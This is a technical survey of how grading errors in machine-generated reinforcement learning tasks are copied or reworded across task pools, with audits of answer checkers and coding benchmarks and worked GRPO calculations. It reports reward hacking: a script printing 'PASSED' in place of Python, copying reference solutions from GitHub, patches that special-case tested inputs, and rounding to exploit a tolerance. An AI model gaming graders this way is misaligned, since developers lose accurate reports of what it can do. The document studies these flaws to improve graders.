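# Repeated and contradictory specification errors in machine-generated reinforcement learning tasks

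## How one specification becomes thousands of graded tasks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a task, the program checks the answer, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open training recipe that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero for any other. The program replaces a second model, trained on human preferences, that was previously used to score answers.

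A task instance consists of a prompt, any files or tools the task requires, and a grader (many papers write "verifier"), which is the program or model that turns an answer into a reward. Writing an instance by hand is slow. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each task in which a model operates desktop and web applications takes hours of expert effort. Developers therefore have language models write the tasks. Wang and colleagues generated 32,112 this way. *AgentMercury* (2026) describes 43,300 investigation tasks set in 4,326 invented companies, and the *SCALECUA* (2026) pipeline produces roughly 35,000 candidate tasks a day. People can read only a sample of the graders at these volumes, and a mistake in the specification used to generate them all may enter training thousands of times.

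### How a reward changes the model

RLVR systems often use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each task the model writes a group of $G$ answers, 64 in the original experiments and far fewer in several later ones. The grader gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, in the simplest case 1 or 0, and the algorithm converts the reward into an advantage:

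$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage measures how much better an answer scored than the other answers to the same task. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Other terms in the objective cap the size of each change and penalise the model for moving far from a reference copy of itself.

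If a correct grader accepts three answers in a group of eight, the mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each accepted answer gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each rejected one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. If the grader had accepted only one of the eight, that answer would have got +2.65; with four accepted, each would have got +1.00. A rare success is therefore reinforced more strongly than a common one. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this bias to dividing by the standard deviation, a step that some variants of the algorithm leave out.

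If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader mistakes, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that such groups are common even when the grader is right. When the grader scores only the final outcome, GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same advantage. Everything else in a rewarded answer, relevant or not, is therefore reinforced as strongly as the part that earned the reward.

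Suppose the grader also accepts one of the wrong answers in the group with three right ones. Four answers now have reward 1, and the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of +1.00. The wrong answer has risen from −0.77 to +1.00, while the right ones have dropped from +1.29 to +1.00. Rewarding a wrong answer is a false positive, and refusing to reward a right one is a false negative. If the grader had instead rejected one of the three right answers, that answer would have fallen from +1.29 to −0.58, and the other two would have risen to +1.73. Either mistake changes the advantage of every answer in the group.

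"Right" and "wrong" here refer to the true reward, which a correct grader would give. The designer partly decides what counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a correct final answer reached through flawed steps is also a false positive. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an unreliable grader by two numbers, the share of wrong answers it accepts and the share of right answers it refuses. Audits find that neither number is reliably close to zero. The two numbers don't show which wrong answers the grader accepts, or whether it accepts the same kind of wrong answer across many tasks.

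### The generation pipeline

A model generates the tasks and their graders from a written specification, which can be very short. In the worked example in *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026), the specification consists of a phrase naming a business domain (procurement and supplier risk), a platform, and a list of three tools that the trained model may use. A language model expands this into what the paper calls a blueprint, which fixes the valid solutions, the data the task needs and the criteria for success before the task itself exists. In the example, a purchasing manager needs to know whether his metals suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region deliver on time. The blueprint lists the relevant table columns and requires a correct answer to report the on-time rate, the threshold that applies, and whether the suppliers meet it.

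The model then writes the task description. Noronha and colleagues deliberately obscure it to make the task harder, but leave the underlying criteria unchanged. Their finished question is whether the vendors are "actually hitting the mark this quarter", with no mention of the metric, the threshold or which calendar quarter is meant.

Files and a reference solution come next, although the order varies. In *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026), a complete task is stored as an instruction, a configuration file, a file that builds the starting workspace, a script containing the reference solution, and private tests. The model in training can access the workspace but not the solution or the tests. *T1* (2026), which also trains models to work in a command-line terminal, lengthens the reference solution first and then updates the workspace, the tests and the instruction to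 match.

The grader consists of clauses that each check one condition in the specification. In the procurement example, a program runs the blueprint's solution logic on the finished tables and finds that 78 of 96 deliveries were on time, or 81.25%, against a threshold of 90%. One clause accepts any reported rate within one percentage point of 81.25%. Another checks that the answer did not use an 85% threshold that belongs to a different metric. Wang and colleagues found that when the agent that built a task's solved state also wrote the grader, it tended to re-check its own construction steps instead of the outcome. They had a second agent write the grader, with access to the task and the starting and solved states but not to the first agent's scripts.

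The last step is filtering. The usual minimum is a replay, in which the reference solution must earn the reward when the grader runs on it in a fresh workspace. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which builds tasks from proposed code changes on GitHub, also requires the grader to fail the code as it stood before the change. A second pass removes any claim in the description that the tests do not check. *CrossEnv* (2026) adds five independent attempts by an agent and keeps the task if at least two pass. Wang and colleagues use a majority vote among language models, then attempts by a stronger model. The audit in *T1* removes tasks with hidden requirements, leaked tests or graders too weak to establish that the goal was met.

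A replay is good at catching graders that reject correct work, but graders that accept too much still pass. Counting successful attempts can even favour such graders, because careless attempts succeed too. The rule in *K2-Horizon* removes graders that accept an untouched workspace, but not those that accept incomplete or incorrect work. Most of these checks also examine one task at a time, so they are poorly suited to finding a mistake that many tasks share.

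### Copying and rewording

Some tasks in a pool share the same text or code. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) train models to obey constraints on their output, such as a maximum number of sentences. The training set attaches 54 constraint templates, 29 of them new and 25 from an older benchmark, to about 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. Each template has a Python function that checks the output. If the prompts are spread evenly across the templates, each function grades more than a thousand tasks, so a bug in one function is present in all of those tasks.

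Tasks can also share material at a higher level, such as a whole application or company. For each of the 94 mock web applications in *CUA-GYM*, the pipeline writes a document with the application's interface, known pitfalls and verification templates, then uses it to generate every task set in that application. In *AgentMercury*, each invented company hosts ten tasks that share the same underlying tables and tools. *SCALECUA* gives every task its own Python judge, which avoids literal copying, but a habit of the model that writes the judges could still appear in all of them. *T1* and *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* both use accepted tasks as seeds for the next round, so a flaw that survives the filter once can pass to later tasks. *T1* limits how much of a round can descend from the same parent.

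The prompt's wording changes in almost every task, and sometimes the other parts of the task change too. In *Envs-FORGE*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite the instruction, data files, reference solution, tests and environment together, because changing only the instruction can leave a task that nobody can grade, or one whose tests no longer fit its stated aim.

Rewording a specification does no harm if the new text is faithful to the old one. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) defines a faithful rewording as one that keeps the original entities, quantities and relations, does not drop, weaken, add or replace any constraint, and leaves exactly the same final answers correct. Paraphrase drift is the change of meaning that builds up as a model rewords a specification and these conditions gradually fail. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed texts through chains of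 machine translation and found that longer chains degraded them more.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how paraphrasing changes the certainty of a claim. Five language models paraphrased single sentences from scientific findings, and between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases changed the original's level of certainty. Most models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. In sentences from radiology reports, the effect grew with repetition, and one model raised the certainty in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. In the scientific sentences, most of the shift happened at the first paraphrase. Instructions to preserve certainty reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it. Another language model judged the changes in certainty, and human annotators agree only weakly on such judgments, so the exact percentages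 deserve some caution. The study did not test grading clauses, but a rewriter that turns "may" into "is" could plausibly turn "should" into "must". Because most models strengthened claims more often than they weakened them, rewording could introduce the same mistake into most of the tasks rather than a mix of different ones.

Contradictions can also arise from a faithful rewording if the grader is a model that reads the task description. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines graders of this type that score a robot's behaviour. Its paraphrasing prompts forbid any change to the task's conditions, but according to its title, the same trajectory can still receive contradictory rewards.

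### The source line

Suppose a company wants a model that writes short data reports. Its specification requires each report to have correct figures and end with a line naming its source. A language model expands this into several thousand tasks, each with its own data and wording. One is about regional sales in March, and another is about hospital admissions. A correct grader would check the figures and the source line.

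In the first version of the story, the clause for the closing line mistakenly grants the full reward to any report whose last line names a source, without checking the figures. The pipeline copies this clause into every task, so every grader accepts reports with wrong figures if they end with a source line. This is a shared error, meaning the same grading mistake is present in many or all task instances. The feature of an answer that causes the mistake is its trigger, which here is the source line. A false positive is exploitable if the model produces its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, and a model whose prompt asks for a source line will often produce one. The filters would struggle to catch this error because the reference report ends with a source line and passes, an empty file fails, and most test attempts succeed.

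In the second version, the rewording causes the errors. Some tasks keep the faulty clause and accept every report with a source line. In others, the sentence about the source has become "say where the figures come from", the reference report names the source in its heading, and the grader requires that nothing follow the last row of the table. These graders reject every report that ends with a source line, however good its figures. The replay doesn't catch this, because the reference report changed along with the grader. These are contradictory errors, mistakes that make some instances reward a behaviour that others penalise. Tasks that openly ask for different things don't have this problem, since the prompt tells the model which behaviour is wanted. Pyatkin and colleagues keep a dictionary of conflicting constraints so that no single prompt demands incompatible things, but two prompts in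 their set may legitimately ask for opposite formats.

A third kind of mistake, the task-specific error, is confined to one task. Suppose the script behind the March sales task skipped a row, so the stored total is too low. The grader for that task will reject the correct total every time. Wrong stored answers are the typical case. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) separates them from flaws in the checking function, which it regards as often fixable engineering problems. That is a fair view of a single checker that engineers maintain by hand, but when a model writes a new grader for each task, the checkers may be as laborious to repair as the answers.

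All three differ from random grader noise, which is redrawn at every grading. If a grader occasionally misreads a report, it may well grade the same report correctly the next time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines noise as random if, given the true reward, the probability of a mistake depends on neither the task nor the answer, and an error as systematic if it is a function of both. Random noise can still affect many answers at once. In one setting, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) flips all the verdicts on a group of answers together, which at that moment looks just like a broken task. But the flips are redrawn each time training returns to the prompt, and the paper states that its controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

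Dividing errors into random and systematic puts shared, contradictory and task-specific errors in the same category, since all three persist and depend on the task or the answer. The division doesn't show whether the mistakes in different tasks reward the same learnable behaviour. For example, two pools of report-writing tasks could contain the same number of wrong verdicts, with every mistake in one pool favouring the source line and the mistakes in the other favouring it in some cases and penalising it in others. Training adds up small updates from all the tasks in a pool, which averages out some of these errors and amplifies others.

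## What audits of tasks and graders find

An audit checks graders without training a model. The auditor either runs a grader on answers known to be right or wrong, or compares a task's description with its tests. Copied errors show up most clearly in mathematics, where a task is often a question with a stored reference answer, and one program compares every answer with its reference. A mistake in that program causes it to misgrade answers even when the task's text is correct, so reading only the tasks would not reveal it.

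### One line of checking code

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four such programs on rewritten versions of 4,990 reference answers. Some rewrites preserve the answer's value, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into an equal decimal, so a checker that rejects one has made a false negative. Others deliberately change the value, for instance by one, and accepting such an answer is a false positive. Nobody had to judge the answers by hand, because the type of rewrite determines whether each one is correct. The audit collected 307,420 verdicts, and its headline figures cover only the forms of answer that each checker is claimed to handle.

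| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Rewrites that got any verdict | Off-by-one answers accepted, reference 10,000 or larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Reference cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 0% |

Math-Verify is an open library, and LaTeX is the markup in which models usually write formulas. The cascade is a reference implementation that looks for an exact match, then compares the two answers as numbers, then tries symbolic algebra. Its numerical step accepts an answer $a$ for a reference $g$ if

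$$\frac{|a-g|}{|g|} \le 10^{-4}$$

When the answer is off by one, the left side is $1/|g|$, which is small enough to pass whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. The cascade therefore rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers below that size and accepted all 206 at or above it. The average false positive rate of 16.0% does not show this threshold. The cascade never rejected a correct answer it could read, so a developer who tried it only on correct answers would have seen some crashes but no wrong verdicts.

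If 16% of the answers in a pool of 100,000 tasks were that large, this one comparison would accept near misses in 16,000 tasks. A model could learn to exploit this by rounding. Rounding a number to five significant figures changes it by at most 0.005%, so the cascade would accept every large answer rounded this way, even where the question asks for an exact integer. Exact answers pass too, so a model would gain from rounding only where the last digits are hard to get right. Xin didn't test rounding or train any models.

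Graders that a model writes for each task also contain tolerances. The procurement grader described earlier accepts any on-time rate within one percentage point of 81.25%. If the pipeline copied that margin into a task where the correct defect rate is 0.5%, the grader would accept a report of zero defects.

Shared errors can be common and still do little harm. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's default configuration, and both configurations reject a correct 1/2 when a full stop follows it. If every task in a pool used this checker, training would discourage the model from putting a full stop after its answers, and the model would lose very little by omitting it.

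The percentages in the table describe artificial rewrites, and models don't produce all of those forms equally often. The two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent rewrites. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) scored about 200,000 real answers from a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with four other rule-based configurations. Switching from one to another changed the sign of at least one advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. Rule-based checkers can also agree and all be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers which found that 38.5% were correct and had been rejected mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

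Software tasks share grading code too. SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark with 731 public tasks from real projects. A model receives a code repository and an instruction, and hidden tests grade the change it makes, called a patch. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a full revision of the benchmark. In 253 tasks, the grading program ran a repository's whole test suite instead of the relevant part, which caused timeouts and memory failures. In 47 tasks, the program that reads the test results dropped failures or assigned tests to the wrong file. Nothing in the patch triggers a timeout, so it can fail good and bad patches alike. If it fails every patch in a group, the model learns nothing from that group.

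A model could more easily learn to exploit another flaw in the same system. The original benchmark ran its tests in the workspace the model had just used, and it restored the test files but not the installed programs. An agent that edits no source code and replaces the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED" therefore gets full marks. This requires no understanding of the task, so the agent can do the same in the next one. Looking up the answer also works across tasks. Dan and colleagues report that a frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and that it solved only 237 of them when GitHub was blocked.

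### Small changes of meaning

Rewording a text can add new mistakes to the ones that copying would preserve. Belem and colleagues studied repeated paraphrases of radiology reports and found that certainty grew, while the share of results less certain than the original stayed flat, below 15% for four of the five models. Distortion was also 9% to 20% higher when the models always chose their most probable next word, so more predictable rewording isn't necessarily more faithful.

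*LLM as a Broken Telephone* includes a test in which models repeatedly rephrased 30 news documents, with instructions to preserve the full meaning. The texts quickly drifted from the originals, and drifted furthest when three different models shared the work. These chains ran past 100 rewordings. A pipeline needs far fewer to expand a specification once, but it builds longer chains when it uses each round's tasks as seeds for the next.

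A fluent paraphrase can change whether a mathematical statement is true. *FormInv* (2026), which measures whether models answer reworded statements consistently, found paraphrases that turn a one-way implication into a false "if and only if". To take an invented example, "every multiple of four is even" is true, but "a number is even if and only if it is a multiple of four" is false. If the stored answer remains "true", the grader rejects the correct answer to the new statement. In a small test with eight planted errors of this kind, at least six of eight models disagreed with the stored answer every time. Such disagreement can't reveal a change of meaning that leaves the stored answer correct, and the test missed one such case.

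None of these studies traces a grading clause through a generation pipeline. The table below gives an invented example of what could happen to such a clause in the pool of report-writing tasks if two sets of tasks derive from the same sentence.

| Rewording | First set of tasks | Second set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Reports may round figures if they say so. | Reports may round figures if they say so. |
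| 1 | Reports can use rounded figures, with a note. | Reports must state any rounding. |
| 2 | Reports should use rounded figures, with a note. | Reports should avoid unstated rounding. |
| 3 | Use rounded figures and add a note. | Reports should avoid rounding. |

Each line is close to the one above it, so a check that compares only neighbouring versions might pass them all, even though the last two lines are opposites. This does no damage if each prompt states its own final rule. But if the prompts keep the original sentence while the graders follow the final rules, the errors are contradictory. Graders in the first set reject exact figures and those in the second reject rounded ones, although the prompts in both sets give the same permission. If nearly all the tasks drifted the way the first set did, which the results on certainty make plausible, they would instead share an error that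 favours rounding.

In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined 500 websites that a language model had generated for training. They found an average of 12.4 defects per website, including contradictions between pages about the same item, and only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible before repair. Contradictions within a single website can make a task impossible, but they don't show whether one task rewards what another penalises.

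### Descriptions that disagree with their tests

The largest audits of mismatches between task descriptions and their tests cover tasks from real software projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a review of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. Agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classed 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and 249 tasks (34.1%) were broken according to their labels. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

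Some of these tests require details that the prompt doesn't mention, and some prompts leave out requirements that a reader couldn't reasonably infer. Other tests check too little, so they accept incomplete work. Some prompts also describe the wrong behaviour. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instruction fails.

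Estimates of how much of the benchmark is faulty depend heavily on what the auditor counts as a fault. The LessWrong page *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports one person's audit of the whole set, which classes 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 tasks, or 66%. But 223 of those needed changes only to their grading files, such as a script that ran too many tests, and another 15 received new wording that fixed no defect. Dan and colleagues also found 141 tasks whose tests required something the instruction never stated, and 15 whose instruction contradicted the tests.

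One of the unstated requirements concerned an application's name. The instruction was to fall back on the name of the application's folder, so two of the model setups reported "Sample.app". The test required "Sample" because the reference patch removes ".app". The team fixed the task by adding this rule to the instruction.

A test can contradict its own task's description without contradicting the tests in other tasks. Learning to write two spaces helps a model with the OpenLibrary task but has no bearing on application names. Most of these mismatches are therefore, in the report's terms, task-specific errors, even when the text and the test flatly contradict each other. They might still reward a broader habit of recalling the project's actual code instead of following the instruction. The audit on LessWrong criticises some tests for this, saying they measure whether a model can guess what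 the maintainers had in mind or has memorised their code.

OpenAI attributes the problem to the tasks' origins, since developers wrote the descriptions for colleagues who could ask questions and wrote the tests to check one particular change. These causes of mismatch apply less when a model writes a description and its tests together. However, the model could put the same misunderstanding into both, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

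SWE-smith is a training set built by injecting bugs into real code and having a language model describe each one. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) compared 873 patches that passed its tests with the reference fixes by running both on the same inputs. In 169 cases (19.4%), the patch and the reference behaved differently on an input that the description mentions. A language model reviewed these cases and judged 60 to be wrong fixes that the tests had rewarded. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the description more closely than the reference did, so the generated text and the reference disagreed. The sample can't be used to estimate how often such disagreements cause false negatives, because it contains only patches that passed.

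### Tests written by models

Rajan also measured how well models write graders, starting with 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark that also uses real software projects. A language model tried to write patches that pass a task's tests but behave differently from the reference fix. It succeeded on 11 tasks, or 22.4%. A stronger model given the same instructions succeeded on an average of 57.8% of tasks over three runs, so the success rate depends on both the attacking model and the tests. The paper's first version gave 28.6% for the first model, close to the figure that Gupta and Joshi cite, but three of the patches counted as successes turned out to be the correct fix.

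The first of these two models then wrote extra tests to block the wrong patches. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference fix and so were defective. Six defective tests from a related run each had a concrete bug, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that reversed a function's documented behaviour. If used as graders, these tests would have given no reward for correct work.

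The 61.9% figure may not hold for generated tasks in general. It comes from 11 tasks, only 8 of which could actually be hacked, and the model was adding tests to an existing project to block a specific wrong patch. A pipeline that generates a task from scratch controls the project and can fit the tests to the solution. It would also usually remove the 65 bad tests before training, because replaying the reference solution exposes them.

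The replay removed tests that reject correct work, but some of the tests it kept accept incorrect work. A language model judged whether the surviving tests blocked the wrong patches. Rajan could check 42 of its positive verdicts by running the code, and 16 were wrong because the test passed on both the reference fix and the wrong patch.

The repaired SWE-Bench Pro shows the same imbalance on a larger scale. Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers spend 404 hours on the flagged tasks. Whenever they repaired a task's instruction, a second engineer, who hadn't seen the original task or its reference patch, had to solve the task from the new text alone. In the finished set of 642 tasks, every reference patch passes and every empty patch fails. Rajan then sampled 100 of those tasks, and for 23 of them a language model found a wrong patch that passed. Having a second engineer solve the task is a strong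 test of whether a careful reader can succeed from the instruction, but it gives little information about how many wrong patches would also pass.

Audits also contain errors. Models made all the judgements that a passing patch in SWE-smith was wrong, and they disagreed. Of the 169 differing cases, the first model marked 60 as wrong and a second marked 88. Reference solutions can be wrong too, and Gupta and Joshi cite errors in those for 11% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They also note that only about half the apparent false positives in an audit of another set, MBPP, proved wrong on inspection.

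### Whether errors share a trigger

A count of flawed tasks doesn't show whether the flaws reward the same behaviour. A rate of 11 flawed tasks in 49 could reflect 11 unrelated flaws, or 11 flaws that reward one habit. Three of the wrong patches that Rajan collected recognise the tested cases and treat them specially. One changes its behaviour when it finds certain test functions running. Another sets security options only for the exact file names in the test. A third, from the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, answers database queries from a table of the 16 queries that the tests use. None of this code would work in another task, but a model could learn to treat tested cases specially throughout a pool of tasks. Other accepted patches are simply incomplete, such as one that loads 400 of 589 components.

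A flaw also doesn't affect training if the model never triggers it. Rajan's attacker could pass nine of the 112 coding tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark with a wrong patch. But model reviewers confirmed only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on that benchmark as wrong (0.9%, a lower bound). In a set of scientific tasks, 5 of 40 graders accepted deliberately corrupted results. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum of each table, and gave full reward to a result whose key locations were missing. An agent instructed to look for loopholes completed attempts on four of those five tasks and exploited none of them.

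Training might change a grader's error rate, because it changes the answers being graded. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader without reference answers that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. The comparison was between different models and involved no reinforcement learning, but it shows that an error rate measured on one model's answers may not hold for another model's, or for the same model's after a few hundred more training steps.

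A measurement of how failures cluster might seem to fill the gap. In the study of real answers, Xin collected 24,998 groups of eight answers, each group for a single task, and calculated how strongly a checker's mistakes cluster within groups. The measure, called the intraclass correlation, is 0 if two answers in the same group are no more alike than two from different groups, and 1 if the checker always gets a whole group right or a whole group wrong. The result was 0.530. The eight answers then carry about as much independent information on the checker's mistakes as

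$$\frac{8}{1 + (8-1)\times 0.530} \approx 1.70$$

answers would. Averaging over a group therefore removes much less of the error than eight independent verdicts would allow. The clustering was strong for answers with square roots (0.685) and weak for those with trailing whitespace (0.093). Part of it may simply reflect difficulty, since a checker may err on most answers to one problem and on none to another, and Xin didn't separate the two effects.

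This correlation is between answers to the same task. In both pools of report-writing tasks from the earlier example, all eight reports in a group might end with a source line and get the same wrong verdict. The correlation within groups would then be just as high in the pool where every task favours the source line as in the pool where half the tasks penalise it. To tell the pools apart, an auditor would have to test the same behaviour with many graders and compare whether their mistakes favour or penalise it. None of the audits here reports that comparison.

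Monitoring a training run catches some errors that a static audit misses. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which trained a model on many coding environments, audited them before training and then merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. One public set had exposed the correct solution through the project's version history, and another had left reference implementations on a branch inside the workspace. In a third, 982 tasks lacked the oracle programs they needed.

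False positives are harder to see during training, because a wrongly accepted answer gets the same reward as a correct one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the observations available during training are not, in general, enough to detect or identify accepted errors. Their correction relies on audits for additional feedback about which answers are correct.

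## What theory predicts for shared and contradictory errors

Whether grading mistakes in different tasks cancel out depends on more than how many are in each direction. A small calculation on the report-writing tasks shows why. This calculation and the later ones on the source line are original to this reference.

### The push on the source line

Let $c$ be the chance that a report's figures are correct, and $q$ the chance that it ends with a source line. In a share $p$ of the tasks, the grader accepts every report with the line. In the rest, it rejects every such report. If a report has no source line, both kinds of grader judge it only on its figures, so they accept it with probability $c$. The line is optional in this model, so a correct grader would ignore it.

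The calculation makes three further assumptions. The line has no effect on whether the figures are correct. The model can't distinguish the two kinds of task, so it writes the line equally often in both. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, not divided by the standard deviation.

In an accepting task, a report with the line earns 1 and a report without it earns $c$ on average, so the line is worth $1-c$. In a rejecting task the line earns nothing and costs $c$. The average gap over the pool is

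$$p(1-c) - (1-p)c = p - c$$

Training acts on the line through its log-odds, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. A small increase in the log-odds makes a report with the line more likely in proportion to $1-q$, and a report without it less likely in proportion to $q$. Weighting each kind of report by its frequency and its advantage gives the average push on the log-odds:

$$q(1-q)(p-c)$$

The group's mean reward drops out because the algorithm subtracts it from both kinds of report. (In a group of eight, the mean includes the answer itself, which shrinks every push to 7/8 of this value but changes no sign.)

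For a weak model with $c = 0.2$, if all the tasks share the error, then $p = 1$ and the gap is 0.8. The gap is the same for ten tasks as for ten thousand, because adding more identical numbers doesn't change their average.

With an even split between accepting and rejecting tasks, the gap is still +0.3. The accepting tasks add 0.8 to the value of the line, while the rejecting tasks subtract only 0.2, because four in five of the reports they reject would have failed anyway. For a stronger model with $c = 0.7$, the same pool gives a gap of −0.2, and training discourages the line. The gap is zero only when the share of accepting tasks equals the share of correct reports.

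| Tasks that accept the line | Gap at c = 0.2 | Wrong verdicts on reports with the line | Gap at c = 0.7 | Wrong verdicts on reports with the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.8 | 80% | +0.3 | 30% |
| 50% | +0.3 | 50% | −0.2 | 50% |
| 20% | 0 | 32% | −0.5 | 62% |
| 0% | −0.2 | 20% | −0.7 | 70% |

The error rate doesn't reliably predict the push. With an even split, half the verdicts on reports with the line are wrong for both models, but the pushes have opposite signs. For the weak model, a pool with 32% wrong verdicts produces no push on the line, while a pool with 20% does.

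Errors that cancel for the line can still do damage elsewhere. The same method gives the push on the log-odds of correct figures:

$$c(1-c)(1-q)$$

Neither kind of grader checks the figures when the line is present, so the model learns to report correct figures only from reports without the line. The share $p$ doesn't affect how fast it learns this. If the line is equally common in both pools, the model therefore learns just as slowly from a contradictory pool as from a pool with a shared error.

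Suppose half the reports have the line at the start, a fifth are correct, and the log-odds of each respond equally strongly to a push. With an even split, by the time half the reports are correct, the line has spread to about 66% of them. The push then reverses, and the line disappears while the figures keep improving. If the error is shared, the push on the line never reverses. When 90% of the reports have the line, only 36% are correct, and the model can still learn about figures from only one report in ten.

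That recovery depends heavily on the assumption that the model learns both behaviors at the same speed. It can probably learn to add a closing line much faster than to get its figures right. If the log-odds of the line move ten times as fast, more than 99.99% of reports have the line before half have correct figures. Almost no group then contains a report without the line for comparison, so in practice a contradictory pool could get stuck as well.

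Dividing by the standard deviation also moves the balance point, because it enlarges advantages most in tasks where one outcome is rare. At $q = 0.5$ and $c = 0.2$, the accepting graders accept 60% of reports and the rejecting graders accept 10%, so in large groups the division gives more weight to the rejecting tasks. The push is then zero when 29% of the tasks accept the line, instead of 20%.

### When the model can tell the wordings apart

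The instruction in the accepting tasks is to write a report that ends with a line naming its source, and in the rejecting tasks it is to say where the figures come from. A capable model may well treat these as different requests. The line then has separate log-odds under each wording, so the opposing updates don't cancel. Training makes the line more likely where it adds $1-c$ to the reward and less likely where it subtracts $c$, until the model follows both rules.

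In effect, the contradictory errors have become two shared errors, each covering part of the pool. In the accepting tasks, every report ends with the line and passes regardless of its figures. In the rejecting tasks, the model has dropped the line, so those graders check its figures properly. An evaluation that used only the rejecting tasks' wording would show that the model gets its figures right, but would not reveal the habit that the other wording triggers.

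Real models probably fall somewhere in between, because the same parameters produce answers to both wordings. Suppose a push under one wording also moves the log-odds under the other, by a fraction $k$ of the original amount. With an even split, $c = 0.2$ and the line equally common under both wordings, the pushes, leaving out the common factor $q(1-q)$, are

$$0.4 - 0.1k \ \text{(accepting wording)} \qquad -0.1 + 0.4k \ \text{(rejecting wording)}$$

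If $k$ is above 0.25, the line at first becomes more common even in the tasks that penalize it. Once nearly every report under the accepting wording includes the line, the accepting tasks reinforce it less, and training on the rejecting tasks can then remove it from their reports. A check halfway through training could therefore give a different result from a check at the end.

The model needs something in the prompt to tell the tasks apart. In the rounding example, the prompts kept the original sentence and only the hidden graders differed. The text therefore does not show which rule applies, and the result $p - c$ holds as long as nothing else in the task, such as the kind of data, reveals which rule the grader uses.

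### How copying helps a model find a flaw

Training can only reinforce a behaviour that the model produces. Suppose the source line is rare, with $q = 0.01$, and the model writes eight reports per task. The chance that a group contains at least one report with the line is

$$1 - 0.99^8 \approx 0.077$$

If the flaw is in one task out of 10,000, a single pass through the pool has about a 92% chance of missing it, and an even chance of at least one hit takes nine passes. If the pipeline copied the flaw into all 10,000 tasks, about 770 groups would contain the line in the first pass even if its frequency stayed constant. Its frequency actually rises, because each hit makes the next one more likely.

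Copying a flaw across tasks matters even more for rarer behaviours. If one report in 100,000 contained the line, a single flawed task would have less than a 0.01% chance of producing it in one pass. If every task in the pool had the flaw, there would be 80,000 sampled reports and a 55% chance that at least one contained the line.

A single hit in an isolated flawed task also barely changes the model's general habits. It raises the log-odds of the line once, but the graders in the other 9,999 tasks give the line no advantage, so those tasks don't reinforce it. When tasks share an error, updates from hundreds of groups raise those log-odds.

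Hard tasks reinforce a discovery most strongly. The other seven reports in the group all fail about 21% of the time at $c = 0.2$ and about 87% of the time at $c = 0.02$. When they do, the report with the line is the only success, and GRPO gives it the advantage of +2.65 worked out earlier for one acceptance in eight.

### Why ten thousand tasks can count as ten

So far every task has had a fixed error. But a developer doesn't know in advance which errors a pipeline will produce, and running it again on the same specification could produce a different mix. The question is then how far the average error in one pool is likely to be from the average over many possible pools.

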